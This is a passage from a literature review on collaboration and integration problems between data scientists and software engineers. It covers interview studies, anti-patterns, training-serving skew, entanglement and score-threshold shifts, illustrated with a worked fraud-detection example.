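The clearest evidence that vocabulary causes trouble between the two professions comes from *Communication Challenges and Practices in AI-based Software Systems* (Paiva, Alves and colleagues, 2025), which is based on 15 interviews, mostly with data scientists and software engineers. One interviewee said the software team believed the model had to be retrained for every prediction. Another described a developer who built an interface for a data format the model did not produce. A manager thought putting a model into production only meant deploying it, while the team was still testing and validating it.

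Even people with similar training can understand "deployment" differently. Shome and colleagues tried out their questions on two PhD students from their own research group, found that the students understood the word differently, and added a definition.

Paiva's interviewees reported rework and confusion as a result. In the semiconductor company, one integration task estimated at 100 hours took about two once the departments had talked directly. But none of these studies traces a failure in a running system to a misunderstood word. In Rio, the problems arose because nobody passed on the necessary information. The engineers did not know which input fields the model required, and the errors appeared when testing began. The team also discovered undocumented changes when components stopped working, though the engineer who mentioned this did not say whether the system was already in use.

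The most serious case in Shome's interviews has the same cause. To save time on coordination, a team chose not to tell the operations team about its development decisions. A changed database query then threatened to corrupt data while the system kept running, and the interviewee thought the damage could have approached millions of euros.

A data scientist at IBM said that people often reported defects when the model had not failed, because they did not understand how it worked.

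However, interviews about collaboration are not a good way to find outages, and it would be hard to tell afterwards that a misread word had caused one. In the fraud detector example, the incident record would show an overloaded server and a queue of 6,000 payments. An engineer could fix this by adding three servers and might never ask why the model had become slower.

### The same gaps with other professions

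The evidence suggests that vocabulary is no more of a problem between data scientists and software engineers than between other pairs of professions. In *Zeno* (2023), a paper about a tool for evaluating models, 14 of 18 practitioners described difficulty explaining model performance to managers and other colleagues. One participant's managers often decided on the basis of the F1 score alone, a single number that combines precision and recall. The fraud model, with 60% precision and 75% recall, has the same F1 score (67%) as a model with 75% precision and 60% recall. The fraud model catches 150 of the 200 frauds and raises 100 false alerts, while the other catches 120 and raises 40, which may be better for a service with few investigators.

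Other examples involve people even further from software:

- In *Trust in Data Science* (2020), a business analyst took a low accuracy score as a sign of failure, while the data science team came to give the score less weight.
- At the semiconductor company, a model marked more defects than human inspectors did, and some colleagues concluded that the model was worse.
- Zhang and colleagues cite a study of biomedical scientists who changed their research question after seeing the first results. The data scientists, who had worked hard on the old question, felt that their time had been wasted.

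Software engineers may be among the easier colleagues for a data scientist to talk to, since both can at least read the code.

The seven participants in Busquim's focus groups did not put shared vocabulary first either. Each voted on several recommendations for each of seven tasks, which gives 49 votes per recommendation. Defining clear responsibilities received full agreement in 47 of the 49 votes, and teaching everyone basic ML concepts and terms in 6. One of the two software engineers did call a common terminology vital, and seven people are too few to settle the matter. But all seven also disagreed, at least in part, that data scientists and software engineers need to work together on evaluating the model, which is where a team decides what "performance" means.

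## Third view: team boundaries and unclear responsibilities cause the failures

The practitioners in Busquim's focus groups agreed far more strongly on defining responsibilities than on teaching everyone the same terms. Other researchers explain the failures mainly in terms of responsibility. They argue that a model can fail to fit its system even when everyone has and understands the relevant facts, because nobody has both the duty and the power to act on them.

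Suppose the data scientist at the payment service needs new labels from the fraud investigators every month and explains this clearly to the investigators' manager. The manager understands but refuses, because the service judges investigators by how many alerts they clear, and recording each answer in the data scientist's format would slow them down. The model keeps relying on last year's frauds, and its recall falls. A fuller document or a shared glossary would not have changed the manager's answer.

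Large software projects depend on dividing the work into components. Engineers agree on what each component will accept and return, and each team builds its own without knowing how the others work inside. The structure of a system therefore tends to match the structure of the organisation that builds it, a pattern known as Conway's law. Teams have to negotiate at the borders between components. Nahar and colleagues studied where those borders lie between data scientists and software engineers, and what goes wrong there.

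### Interviews in 28 organisations

The researchers based their questions on 15 papers that discussed problems between people of different backgrounds. The 45 practitioners they interviewed all worked on systems in use or meant for use, and each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers recruited most of them from outside the largest technology companies, because most organisations that have recently adopted machine learning are smaller and face different difficulties. Of the 28 organisations, six were big technology companies, 11 were mid-size technology companies, five were startups, two were consultancies, and four were outside the technology industry.

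For each organisation, the researchers drew a map of who was responsible for the model, the data, the deployment and the finished product, and marked where each problem arose. In their terms, the model team is responsible for the model, and the product team is responsible for the product that uses it.

They also compared the interviews with 61 earlier papers, and sent the interviewees a summary and a full draft, asking them to look for errors and disagreements. Ten of the 45 replied. All agreed in general, and the researchers changed details about two organisations. This is a good check on whether they understood the interviewees but a weaker one on causes, since someone who blamed another team in an interview will probably agree with a draft that does the same.

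Patterns appeared at three points where the teams have to deal with each other (requirements, training data, and integrating the model into the product), but no clear pattern appeared across whole organisations.

### Requirements: model first or product first

In the 13 organisations that built the model first, the model's capabilities shaped what the product would do, and a separate product team typically joined late, with little bargaining power. Model teams that collected requirements themselves tended to ask about the model and neglect the rest of the product. One consultancy's customers liked the results but disliked how the system looked and worked.

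In the 13 cases that started from a product, the product team could make promises before asking the data scientists. A data scientist at a big technology company recalled a project manager who wanted to claim that a system would have no false positives, which a fraud detector can guarantee only by never raising an alert.

The two organisations that worked on both in parallel reported fewer problems, and an interviewee from one of them said the data scientists could discard unrealistic requirements early. Two organisations are too few to show that the order of work made the difference.

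Whichever came first, model teams often had to guess what the product needed. A data scientist at the same consultancy said there was not always a specification of what data the client had, what data it expected to have, or what it wanted the model to do. Some model teams bypassed the product team and asked the client directly.

Nineteen interviewees said they could not estimate how long a model would take, since building one means running experiments that may not work. The product team, meanwhile, often has a delivery date. Three interviewees reported that their teams had deployed substandard models when time ran out. The people who released them knew the models were not good enough but did so because of the schedule, so these failures did not require a wrong assumption about the model.

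### Training data: who supplies it

The most common complaints were about training data. In most organisations, the people who built the model did not collect or own the data, and data scientists in almost every project were dissatisfied with what they received. How much they could do about it depended on who supplied the data.

| Who supplies the data | Organisations | Model team's bargaining power | Typical complaint |
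|---|---|---|---|
| The product team | 7 | Low | Too little data, of poor quality, delivered once |
| Public sources | 5 | Little or none | Errors in the data and nobody to ask about them |
| A company hired to collect or label data | 6 | High | Vague instructions and hidden assumptions |
| Another part of the same organisation | 13 | Low | Refusals, and changes without warning |

(Three organisations appear in two rows.)

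At a startup that sets prices for online shops, a data scientist received a spreadsheet with 50 rows to build a model from. Product teams also tended to treat data as a one-time delivery, although models need new data regularly when there is data drift. Eight interviewees had seen training-serving skew, where models did well on the data provided but worse in use.

The clearest case for the third view comes from a company outside the technology industry, where a data scientist building a forecasting model for warehouses asked the team that ran the company's central database for data. The team would not spend the time because the project's contribution to profits was hard to measure. It had understood the request, so the problem was not missing information or a misunderstanding.

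Model teams that hired their own data suppliers were noticeably more satisfied, as one would expect if bargaining power matters. Power over the suppliers removed the refusals, but the teams still had to state every assumption. A product manager working on autonomous cars gave several labelling companies the same specification, and their labels disagreed widely because the specification was unclear.

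### Integration: code, interface or one team

Organisations also differed in who turned a trained model into something the product could use.

- In 18 of the 28, the model team deployed the model and usually gave the product team an interface to call.
- In four, the model team handed over model files or training code, and the product team deployed it, sometimes after rewriting the code.
- In five, a single team or a single person did everything.
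- One startup had a separate team just for deploying models.

Running a model behind an interface takes considerable engineering skill, which varied widely among the 18 model teams. Five teams were mostly data scientists with little engineering experience, seven were mostly software engineers who had picked up some data science, and six were a mixture.

Nahar and colleagues found people doing work they had not chosen or did not know how to do. The data scientist in the warehouse project struggled to persuade the team lead to hire an engineer, and did not want deployment to become the main part of the job. An interviewee at a big technology company said that some colleagues titled machine learning engineers were really software engineers who copied code without understanding it and did not know, for example, what overfitting was (when a model memorises its training examples). In both cases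 someone was responsible for the work but lacked the means to do it well. Practitioners disagree about whether data scientists should do this engineering work at all.

### How a wrong assumption lasts until the end

The researchers found data scientists working in isolation in every type of organisation. They had weak requirements and little knowledge of the wider product, and worked closely with other people only at integration. At a food recommendation company, for example, a data scientist said the product team and the model team had assumed different inputs for the model and discovered this late in the project, after much back and forth.

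The payment service could end up in the same position. In January, the teams agree that the product will send the model the amount of each payment. The model team trains on a table of amounts in euros. The product team has no model yet, so it writes its code against a stand-in that returns random scores, and its code sends amounts in whole cents. By April every test has passed, because each team has tested against its own assumption. When they connect the two parts in May, a payment of €12 arrives as 1,200. That is a valid amount, so no error message appears, but there are far too many alerts. Both teams repeat their tests and find nothing wrong.

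Isolation allowed the wrong assumption to survive for four months while both teams built on it, though it did not create the assumption. A joint test with ten payments in February would have exposed the error. Lewis and colleagues would count this case as an ML mismatch, since one sentence about units would have prevented it. On the third view, nobody said that sentence because neither team had the job of checking the other's assumptions before May.

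### Tests and telemetry that nobody owns

Somebody has to test the whole system after integration, but five interviewees from model teams indicated that their responsibility ended when they delivered a model evaluated for accuracy. In several organisations, the product team also had no plans to test the whole system, or tested it only occasionally. Other organisations gave the task to an existing quality assurance department that had never tested a product containing a model. For the payment service, this could mean that the data scientist has measured precision and recall and the engineers have tested the payment screen, but nobody has checked whether an alert blocks a card before the next purchase.

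Monitoring had the same gap. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry. It belonged to the product or operations team, and the model team could not always see it. Four interviewees relied on the product team to tell them when something seemed wrong. Many organisations decided when to retrain a model by intuition or by looking at a few results.

This changes how to read the largest gap in the 2021 mismatch study, where Lewis and colleagues treated telemetry as information that one role had and another needed. In the interview study, 17 of the organisations had no telemetry to share. Someone would first have had to decide to collect it, find the money and assign an engineer. A descriptor listing the telemetry a data scientist needs might prompt that decision, but it would not give anyone the authority to make it.

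### What managers say in public

Mailach and Siegmund (2023), in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, looked for the same problems in recorded talks and conversations published by the MLOps community, a group of more than 11,000 members who share experience of deploying and running models ("MLOps"). From 210 videos recorded between April 2020 and May 2022, they analysed 73, totalling 66 hours. They identified 17 "anti-patterns", bad outcomes that recur across organisations, and grouped them into seven contexts under three broad causes: organisational silos, poor communication and a lack of leadership.

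| Context | Broad cause | Anti-patterns | Talks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a model into the product | Silos | Long release cycles; tension between teams; blocked data scientists | 27 |
| Getting data from the team that produces it | Silos | Refused requests; code that depends on another team's database; incomplete data | 12 |
| Duplicate work | Communication | Features nobody else can find or reuse; duplicate infrastructure; systems that bypass the IT department | 10 |
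| Managers and data scientists | Communication | Tension over results; burnt-out data scientists | 7 |
| Hiring | Leadership | Staff with the wrong skills; data scientists with no product to work on | 14 |
| Choice of tools | Leadership | Tools that suit one developer's CV and nobody else | 6 |
| Choice of product | Leadership | Endless prototypes; machine learning for everything; products without the data or staff they need | 34 |

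The talk counts come from the researchers' list of sources for each context. The researchers warn against treating frequency as a measure of severity, and a speaker may describe one context briefly and another at length. Still, the most common subject was the choice of product, which managers and executives control. That choice has little to do with how well data scientists and engineers work together. One speaker told a company to stop hiring data scientists for work on databases and reports. The managers thought data scientists suited the job because their title had "data" in it.

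The counts cannot show that organisational causes are more common than technical ones. For the first half of their sample, Mailach and Siegmund searched transcripts for the word "team" and kept the talks about social and organisational difficulties. They used their initial findings to choose the rest. A talk about a model that failed because of a bug in a software library would have had little chance of being included.

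### From one handover to three complaints

The three anti-patterns in the first row of the table are the ones closest to ML mismatch, and they reinforce each other. Applied to the fraud detector, the sequence would go like this:

1. The data scientist finishes a model and hands over the code, the learned values and the calculations for features such as average spending.
2. The engineers cannot use the calculations as they are, because the live system runs in another programming language and reads from another database. They rewrite them.
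3. Somebody has to check that the rewritten version gives the same scores. The engineers do not know what to expect from the model, so they ask the data scientist, repeatedly.
4. The data scientist spends these weeks answering questions instead of improving the model. This is the "blocked data scientist".
5. Fraudsters change their methods and the service needs a new version. Nobody has written down how the last handover worked, so the teams start again from the beginning. This is the "long release cycle".
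6. Each side notices mainly the work that the other side causes. One speaker described software engineers who called a model crazy and far too complicated, and data scientists who replied that it was dead easy. This is the "tension between teams".

Another speaker described needing weeks of meetings and emails just to help a colleague load a model's learned values, then repeating the process for the next version.

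Mailach and Siegmund report that the problem persisted when data scientists deployed their own models. The data scientists were still blocked, because deployment left them no time to build new models. The researchers saw all three anti-patterns regardless of which team was responsible for deployment.

This fits poorly with the view that the boundary causes the trouble, and so do the two causes that the researchers list for this row: a clash of cultures and tools, and a lack of skill on each side in the other's field. Although the heading is "organisational silos", the clash belongs to the second view, and the lack of skill would remain even if everybody worked in one room.

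The context concerning data includes one of the few accounts in this literature of a model that did well in training but failed in live use. The person who built it later discovered by chance that the training data had come from only one of several streams. Another speaker warned of teams that change the meaning of a data field without knowing that a model elsewhere depends on it. The organisational explanation is persuasive here, because a team cannot warn the people who use its data if it does not know about them.

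### A company without a permanent ML team

Azamnouri and colleagues studied one organisation more closely, the semiconductor company mentioned earlier. They interviewed 12 practitioners in ten sessions and identified 16 challenges in collaboration and communication. The company has a matrix structure, in which people belong to departments but join projects according to their expertise. It has no central machine learning team.

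Unclear roles and duties came up most often. One participant said that people often assume data modelling, storage and the underlying platform belong to some other department, but that the boundaries are not always clear. Another described several groups with no clear division of work. A physicist felt the lack of a technical leader who could "hold all the strings together" when the company worked with outside partners. The researchers found that projects lacked an agreement on who does which part, and they conclude that overlapping roles are not themselves the problem.

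Seven participants mentioned fragmented communication at the start of projects, and six mentioned colleagues who knew too little about machine learning. Four people mentioned each of the next five challenges:

- not knowing what skills colleagues have
- repeated work
- unclear goals
- too few staff
- poor documentation

Only one or two people reported each of the remaining eight, so the total of 16 reflects the variety of complaints more than how common they are. Some of the challenges are also hard to blame on team boundaries or unclear roles. For example, one data scientist had been given several times as much work as one person could do, and responded by building many prototypes rather than finishing a few systems.

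One integration task in the study took about two hours instead of an estimated 100. A process engineer explained that the people involved had expected a simple handover and did not clearly understand the requirements, while other departments did not know what they could deliver. A direct conversation cleared up the confusion.

The conversation saved 98 hours only if the estimate was realistic. If the task had always needed two hours, the conversation corrected a bad estimate, and the saving would be whatever work people would have done because of that estimate, or the value of a project they might have cancelled. Only one participant told the story, and nobody recorded the hours. The story also fits the missing-information view at least as well as this one, because people learned facts from the conversation and nobody's responsibilities changed.

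### Accounts from one side

All three studies rely on what people say about their own work, and all three include few software engineers. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 23 people who focused on machine learning and nine who focused on software engineering. The 12 participants at the semiconductor company included six data scientists, one ML engineer, two software developers and a system developer. Managers and other leaders made up 59% of the speakers in the recorded talks, while data scientists and engineers, whom the published breakdown doesn't separate, made up 23%.

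In 14 of the 28 organisations, the interview study had only one participant. This matters more here than it did for missing information, because a data scientist can usually say what fact was missing, but bargaining power involves two parties who will see it differently. The 14 include the food company with the two sets of inputs and the company whose database team refused to help, and in both the participant was a data scientist.

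The database team might have described the refusal differently. If it had ten requests and time for three, and nobody could say what the forecasting model would earn, refusing was sensible. The refusal hurt the project but may not have hurt the company. An interview with the people who were refused cannot show whether the company was badly organised or was right to spend its time elsewhere.

The sample included few software engineers, but engineers did complain in the interviews about poor, undocumented code, and the recorded speakers reported complaints from both sides. However, the finding that model teams lack power over data comes almost entirely from members of those teams.

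### The missing comparison with ordinary software

Teams that build payroll systems also argue about requirements, wait for data from other departments and leave tests without an owner. To show that machine learning makes these problems worse, a study would have to compare projects with and without a model, ideally in the same organisation, and none of the three did.

Nahar and colleagues note that some of the poor practices they heard about also occur in traditional projects. Mailach and Siegmund leave open whether the anti-patterns they describe are specific to ML-enabled systems or are general problems of software engineering. Azamnouri and colleagues say it is hard to separate the habits of one company from the problems of its industry.

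Some of the difficulties seem to come from using a model. An ordinary software component does not need a constant supply of new data from another department, and its developers can usually say roughly what it will do before they build it. We might therefore expect ML components to require more negotiation between teams, but the interviews do not measure how much more.

### Traces in open-source projects

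Evidence from repositories, where developers store code and discuss changes, does not depend on anyone's memory. Researchers have used software to search repositories for "community smells", communication patterns that suggest an unhealthy project. In one such pattern, the organisational silo, groups of developers communicate with each other only through one or two people.

Annunziata, Lambiase and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Communities of ML-Enabled Systems Smell?*, examined 188 open-source ML projects in three-month periods over their first two years. The share of projects with a silo rose from 40% in the first period to 58% in the last, but the researchers still consider silos less common in ML projects than in traditional software. They base this comparison on earlier studies of other projects, not on a comparison group of their own, so it is weak evidence against the third view. It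 does not support the idea that machine learning produces unusually many silos.

Cynthia, Almarimi and Roy (2025), in *How Do Community Smells Influence Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Projects?*, found silos in 117 of 155 projects (75%). They looked at an average of about 42 releases per project, so silos had many chances to appear. They also counted comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as a note to clean up confusing code later. In 22 of the 36 projects they tested, releases with more community smells also had more of these comments. For silos alone, the correlation was statistically significant in eight of the 22.

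Projects tend to gain contributors and code as they age, so silos and admitted shortcuts can both increase without either causing the other. The researchers did find that both rose over time in many projects. An admitted shortcut is also not a failure, and a programmer who writes "fix this later" may be more careful than one who writes nothing.

Neither detection tool has information about people's professions. If a tool finds two groups that hardly talk to each other, they may be data scientists and software engineers, or the developers of the Windows and Linux versions. Annunziata and colleagues suggest that data scientists are often responsible for another pattern, uncooperative and condescending behaviour, but they take this from earlier literature and did not identify any data scientists in their projects.

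*The Product Beyond the Model* (2023) does identify contributors' professions. Its researchers spent 10 to 15 hours on each of 30 open-source products that contain a model, and looked up the main contributors' backgrounds. They found little sign of silos, and people from both backgrounds often changed both the ML code and the other code. Only five projects published a list of who was responsible for what, and the lists did not always match the work. One project's official data team had made no recorded changes to the ML code.

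However, this is a poor test of what happens in companies. Thirteen of the products had a single main contributor, so they could not have had silos. Of the 92 main contributors whose background the researchers could classify, 74 were software engineers and only ten were ML specialists. The researchers also suspect that some collaboration took place outside the repositories. The study does show that unassigned responsibilities are normal in small open-source projects, including popular ones, so a lack of assigned roles does not by itself stop a product from working.

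### Recommendations without trials

The advice in these studies is mostly what participants thought would help. Nahar and colleagues recommend involving data scientists early, writing down what each team expects of the data, and planning who will test and monitor the system. Organisations that already had monitoring strongly endorsed monitoring, but they were often big technology companies with more money, more engineers and longer experience, any of which could explain why they had fewer problems.

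Speakers in the recorded talks recommended mixed teams, pairs of data scientists and engineers, and people who can translate between the two groups. They also recommended model registries, which store each model with its code, data and settings, and feature stores, which keep one shared definition of each feature for both training and use. Mailach and Siegmund say these tools ease the symptoms more than they remove the causes. About 15% of the speakers' companies sell or run ML platforms, so some have a commercial interest in the advice.

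In the semiconductor study, regular meetings were the most popular of 19 suggested remedies. Only four participants proposed clearer roles, although unclear roles were the most common complaint. Nine remedies had only one supporter each, and a data scientist who had been in the job for a year suggested six of them. None of the three studies followed a team that adopted a remedy to see whether fewer models then failed.

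## Fourth view: a trained model resists an ordinary interface

A fourth explanation attributes the problem to the trained model itself. On this view, other software cannot safely rely on a model without accounting for its internals, so the interfaces between them will keep breaking no matter who builds them. Most advice about teams, by contrast, is based on the assumption that data scientists and software engineers could divide the work cleanly if each group had clear duties.

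Teams can build components separately only if each team can learn what it needs about the other components from their interfaces. Someone who calls a sales-tax function needs to know its inputs, its output and the tax rules it follows. A colleague can rewrite the function to run faster, and if it returns the same amounts, nobody else has to change anything. The fraud detector's interface looks just as simple, but nobody can state which score the model should return for a particular payment. If the engineers could write a full specification, they could write the program and would not need the model. Sculley, Holt and colleagues point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper from Google, that people need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the desired behaviour in code without relying on outside data.

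*Towards ML Engineering* (Katsiapis, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2020), a history of Google's ML platforms, describes the difference in terms of contracts, meaning what a caller may rely on. Ordinary programs usually have strong contracts, while a model's are weaker and statistical, such as sufficient accuracy on a set of labelled examples. People can check a model's contracts only in aggregate.

The difference is one of degree. Nahar and colleagues note that developers rarely specify ordinary interfaces in full either, and that people often have to look for information the description leaves out. The tax function's description might omit how long a call takes, while the fraud model's omits the answer itself.

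### A better model that overloads the reviewers

Suppose a payment service handles 1,000,000 transactions a day and sends every one that scores above 0.8 to human reviewers. The current model scores 2% of them above 0.8, which means 20,000 reviews a day. The reviewers can handle 25,000.

The data scientist trains a replacement that is better at telling fraud from genuine payments. It takes the same inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1, so the interface is unchanged and every software test passes. But its scores tend to be higher, and 5% of transactions now score above 0.8. The reviewers receive 50,000 cases a day and fall behind by 25,000. After four days, 100,000 transactions are waiting, and a thief the new model correctly detected may have days to keep spending.

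A change in the training data could cause this. Fraud is rare, so to save time the data scientist might keep every fraud but only one in ten genuine payments. The odds of fraud in this sample are ten times the real odds, and the model learns these higher odds. A payment with a real fraud probability of 29% has odds of 0.29/0.71, or about 0.4. Ten times that is 4, which gives a score of 4/5 = 0.8. A model trained on all the payments would give 0.8 only to a payment with an 80% probability of fraud. To restore the threshold's old meaning, the engineer would have to raise it to 40/41, about 0.976.

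Multiplying all the odds by ten leaves the payments in the same order, from most to least suspicious. Data scientists often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that a random fraudulent payment scores higher than a random genuine one. AUC would not show the shift because it depends only on the order. Precision at 0.8 would show it, but the data scientist would have to know that the service used 0.8.

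Real fraud services have this problem. Correia, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, write that retraining inevitably shifts the distribution of scores and invalidates existing thresholds. They work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and write about services that score transactions for many clients. Each client keeps its thresholds in its own systems, so the company that retrains the model does not control them. Sift, another fraud-detection company, describes a multinational shop that might set its thresholds to block 0.5% of orders in the United States and 0.7% in Germany. With the same thresholds, a model with a different distribution of scores would change both percentages.

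Teams also replace models often. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), businesses retrain and redeploy fraud models more often than their other models because fraudsters adapt. *When to Retrain* (2026) describes teams that retrain every night or whenever an alarm goes off, and adds that production systems commonly retrain on a fixed schedule by default. A service that retrains weekly could invalidate a threshold 52 times a year.

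### How a change spreads

Sculley and colleagues call the underlying problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the data scientist gives the fraud model a new feature, the distance from the card's previous purchase. The learning algorithm redistributes the weight it had placed on the amount, the shop and the number of payments that day, so even payments made close to the previous one get new scores. Changing the learning settings or the sampling method has the same effect, as in the example above.

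Improvements to other systems can also harm a model. Suppose another team supplies a risk score for each shop, and a bug doubles every score. The fraud model learned from the doubled scores, so it treats 0.4 as ordinary. When the other team fixes the bug, the risky shops drop from 0.8 to 0.4, and the model stops flagging them. Sculley and colleagues warn of this kind of silent correction. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the input until somebody has tested the new version, but the copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain both versions.

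A system that combines several models can become less accurate when one of them becomes more accurate. Suppose three models vote on ten payments. Model A is wrong about payments 1, 2 and 3, model B about 4, 5 and 6, and model C about 7, 8 and 9. No payment gets two wrong votes, so the majority is right about all ten. The data scientist then improves model A, which is now wrong only about payments 4 and 5. Model B is also wrong about those two, so the majority is now wrong about both.

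A model's output may also have users its makers do not know about. A marketing team might find the fraud scores in a log and use them to decide who gets a discount. The next retraining would then change who gets a discount, which the data scientist would have no reason to expect. Sculley and colleagues call such users "undeclared consumers" and suggest restricting access to prevent them.

They also object to passing bare numbers between components. They would rather each prediction came with information about the model that produced it and how to use it. If every score had a version label, the payment service could reject a threshold set for a different model.

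The paper draws on the experience of engineers who ran such systems at Google, but it does not count failures. Its best-known figure is an estimate that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code" for getting data in and out of general-purpose packages. Sculley and colleagues also suggest that glue code and tangled data preparation may have a root cause in "overly separated research and engineering roles", and they recommend mixed teams. Their explanation is therefore only partly about the component, and this part of it is close to the third view.

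### Evidence from practitioners

Four years later, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, reported similar difficulties at Microsoft. They interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior roles, and then surveyed 4,195 employees, receiving 551 responses. They concluded that models are harder to keep separate than ordinary software modules because engineers cannot easily extend a model by adding another to it, and because models in the same system affect each other's training and tuning even when their code is separate. Teams that build different models therefore still have to work closely together.

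Their example of the first reason is now out of date. They wrote that nobody could yet take a language model for English, add a separate model for ordering pizza, and expect the two to work together. A single general language model can now take the order. Alenezi (2026) writes in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* that developers of systems built on such models often revise written instructions or a collection of reference documents where they would once have trained a model.

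The Microsoft survey also shows which difficulties fade with experience. Amershi and colleagues divided 308 respondents into three groups by their years of work with AI and ranked the difficulties each group mentioned.

| Difficulty | Rank, least experienced | Rank, middle group | Rank, most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| Changing, evaluating and deploying models | 15 | 6 | 4 |

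Experienced people complained much less than beginners about integrating models, so connecting a model seems to be a skill that people can learn. This counts against the view that models simply resist integration. Experience seems to help less with a model that keeps changing, which fits the threshold example. The researchers caution, however, that experienced people probably get the harder tasks. The survey results also contain no count of entanglement itself, so the conclusion about it rests on the researchers' reading of their data and on discussions with ML experts at the company.

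In *A Taxonomy of Software Engineering Challenges for Machine Learning Systems*, Lwakatare, Raj and colleagues (2019) tried to identify when each difficulty appears. They used 12 interviews from late 2018 to study systems at six companies, and arranged the uses of machine learning in five stages.

| Stage | Examples of difficulties | Systems at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment or prototype | Vague problem, no agreed baseline | Quality prediction for a paper mill |
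| Use in non-critical functions | Training-serving skew, few labelled examples | Music tagging, fault prediction for mobile networks |
| Use in critical functions | Strict limits on delay, results that are hard to reproduce | Automated driving, data labelling, a platform for online experiments |
| Models that feed other models | Entanglement, undeclared consumers | Processing of sales emails |
| Models that retrain themselves | Little practical guidance on the learning methods | None |

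On this account, a company with one model in a minor function would encounter skew first, and entanglement only once its models depended on each other. That is plausible, but the evidence for the later stages is thin. Only one company had reached the fourth stage, and the researchers cite Sculley's paper for undeclared consumers, so this is not independent confirmation.

Practitioners at the six companies mostly described difficulties with infrastructure, access to data, inconsistent labels and poor logs. At the sales email company, the Monday queue of messages had once taken almost 24 hours to clear. The concern closest to the fourth view came from a platform company, which worried that changes in data sources could invalidate its customers' models.

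### Training-serving skew, step by step

Skew is the one difficulty in this group that has been measured. For example, the nightly summary made the fraud detector faster but reduced its recall, and the feature responsible was the number of payments made with the card that day.

1. The data scientist computes the feature from a finished table of last year's payments. One thief made seven payments between 14:00 and 15:00, then an eighth. For the eighth payment, the table gives a count of 7.
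2. From many such rows, the learning algorithm finds that a high count suggests fraud.
3. The data scientist tests the model on rows from the same table, and it catches most of the frauds.
4. In the live system, the nightly summary supplies the counts.
5. A new thief steals a card and makes seven payments in an hour. For the eighth, the model receives last night's count, which is 0, and returns a low score.

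Since 0 is a valid count, no error message appears. The same would happen if the engineer had rewritten the calculation slightly differently, or if the training table had included information not yet available at the time of the payment. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes the established remedies for those two problems. Developers can use the same code for training and live use, and build each training row from the values as they stood at the time of the payment. Feature stores support both practices. Alenezi writes that they eliminate skew "by construction", which is too strong, because a correctly computed value can still be hours old when the model receives it.

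Skew can also begin before anyone writes production code. Nahar and colleagues found that it often came from inadequate training data combined with unclear information about production data, so the model team could not judge whether its examples were representative. Lwakatare and colleagues also blame a lack of critical analysis of the training data. This problem belongs largely to the first view, since somebody in the organisation may well have known what the production data looked like.

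#### A measured case

The food delivery company DoorDash uses a model to predict whether a person who sees a restaurant's advertisement will place an order. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last-mile Delivery Marketplace*, report that a new version's AUC was 4.3% lower in live use than in their tests. They considered three possible causes: differences in the features between the two settings, changes in customers' behaviour, and problems with the machines serving the model.

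To find out, they built two kinds of test set. One kind contained the feature values that the live system had recorded when it made its predictions. For the other, they looked up the values afterwards in stored tables, using those from one day before each advertisement appeared. The new model had learned from looked-up values, and the old one from recorded values.

| Model | Period | Feature values | AUC compared with the old model in September on recorded values |
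|---|---|---|---|
| Old | September | Recorded live | (baseline) |
| New | September | Recorded live | −1.80% |
| New | September | Looked up afterwards | +2.45% |
| Old | June | Looked up afterwards | +0.77% |
| New | June | Looked up afterwards | +2.50% |

On values looked up in the stored tables, the new model did almost equally well in June and September, so a change in customers' behaviour could not explain the gap. On the values recorded live in September, its result was 4.25 points lower than on looked-up ones, which accounts for nearly the whole gap. The new model was about 1.7 points ahead of the old one on the stored tables in June but 1.8 points behind on the live values, so anyone who relied on the tests would have replaced a better model with a worse one.

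Li and colleagues traced the difference to two faults in how features were supplied. New values took one to two days to reach the live system, and the upload program added and overwrote entries without promptly removing old ones, so outdated values could remain. The team changed the training data to match the real delay and began recording live values for the features most at risk, which reduced the gap to 0.76%. The same round of work, which also added new features, raised the rate of orders after an advertisement by 1.6%, but the published figures do not show how much of that came from narrowing the gap.

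This is one company's account of one system, so it doesn't show how common skew is. Its strength is that the team tested rival explanations against data instead of relying on memory.

At LinkedIn, AI agents now generate, check and tune models, while engineers review the code and decide what to deploy. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) lists possible skew as a central limitation, because a model that matches or improves on earlier test results can still behave differently with live traffic. Running the generated code catches some errors but cannot establish that two models are equivalent for all inputs. The paper does not report an actual failure from skew, but the limitation suggests that changing who writes the model does not remove the problem.

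### Specifying a model by its results

Recent work has softened the claim that a model has no specification. In Alenezi's synthesis, a specification consists of a set of test data, a list of measures, and a limit for each measure. A model is acceptable if it stays within all the limits. For the large payment service, the test data could be last week's transactions, with these limits:

- the model catches at least 75% of the frauds
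- at most 2.5% of transactions score above 0.8
- the system returns each score within half a second

The replacement model, at 5%, would fail the second condition before any reviewer saw a case. This condition is also easy to test accurately, because a week of transactions gives seven million scores. The first condition is harder to test accurately because frauds are few. If the test data contain 200 frauds and the model catches 150, the estimate of 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%, so a decision to pass the model has a known risk of error.

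Data drift can also push a model out of the acceptable range even if nobody has changed it. Automatic checks on incoming data are meant to catch this.

Some models do seem to fit behind a stable interface. *zScore-N* (2026) describes a company that rates the reputation of cryptocurrency wallets and replaced a hand-written formula with a neural network. The company's partners kept the same interface and score range. Networks trained from different random starting values agreed to within a sixth of a point, and the developers conclude that scheduled retraining returns an equivalent model. But their evidence covers only random variation in training, and new training data could still move the scores. Keeping the range fixed is not enough either, since the payment service's scores stayed between 0 and 1 throughout.

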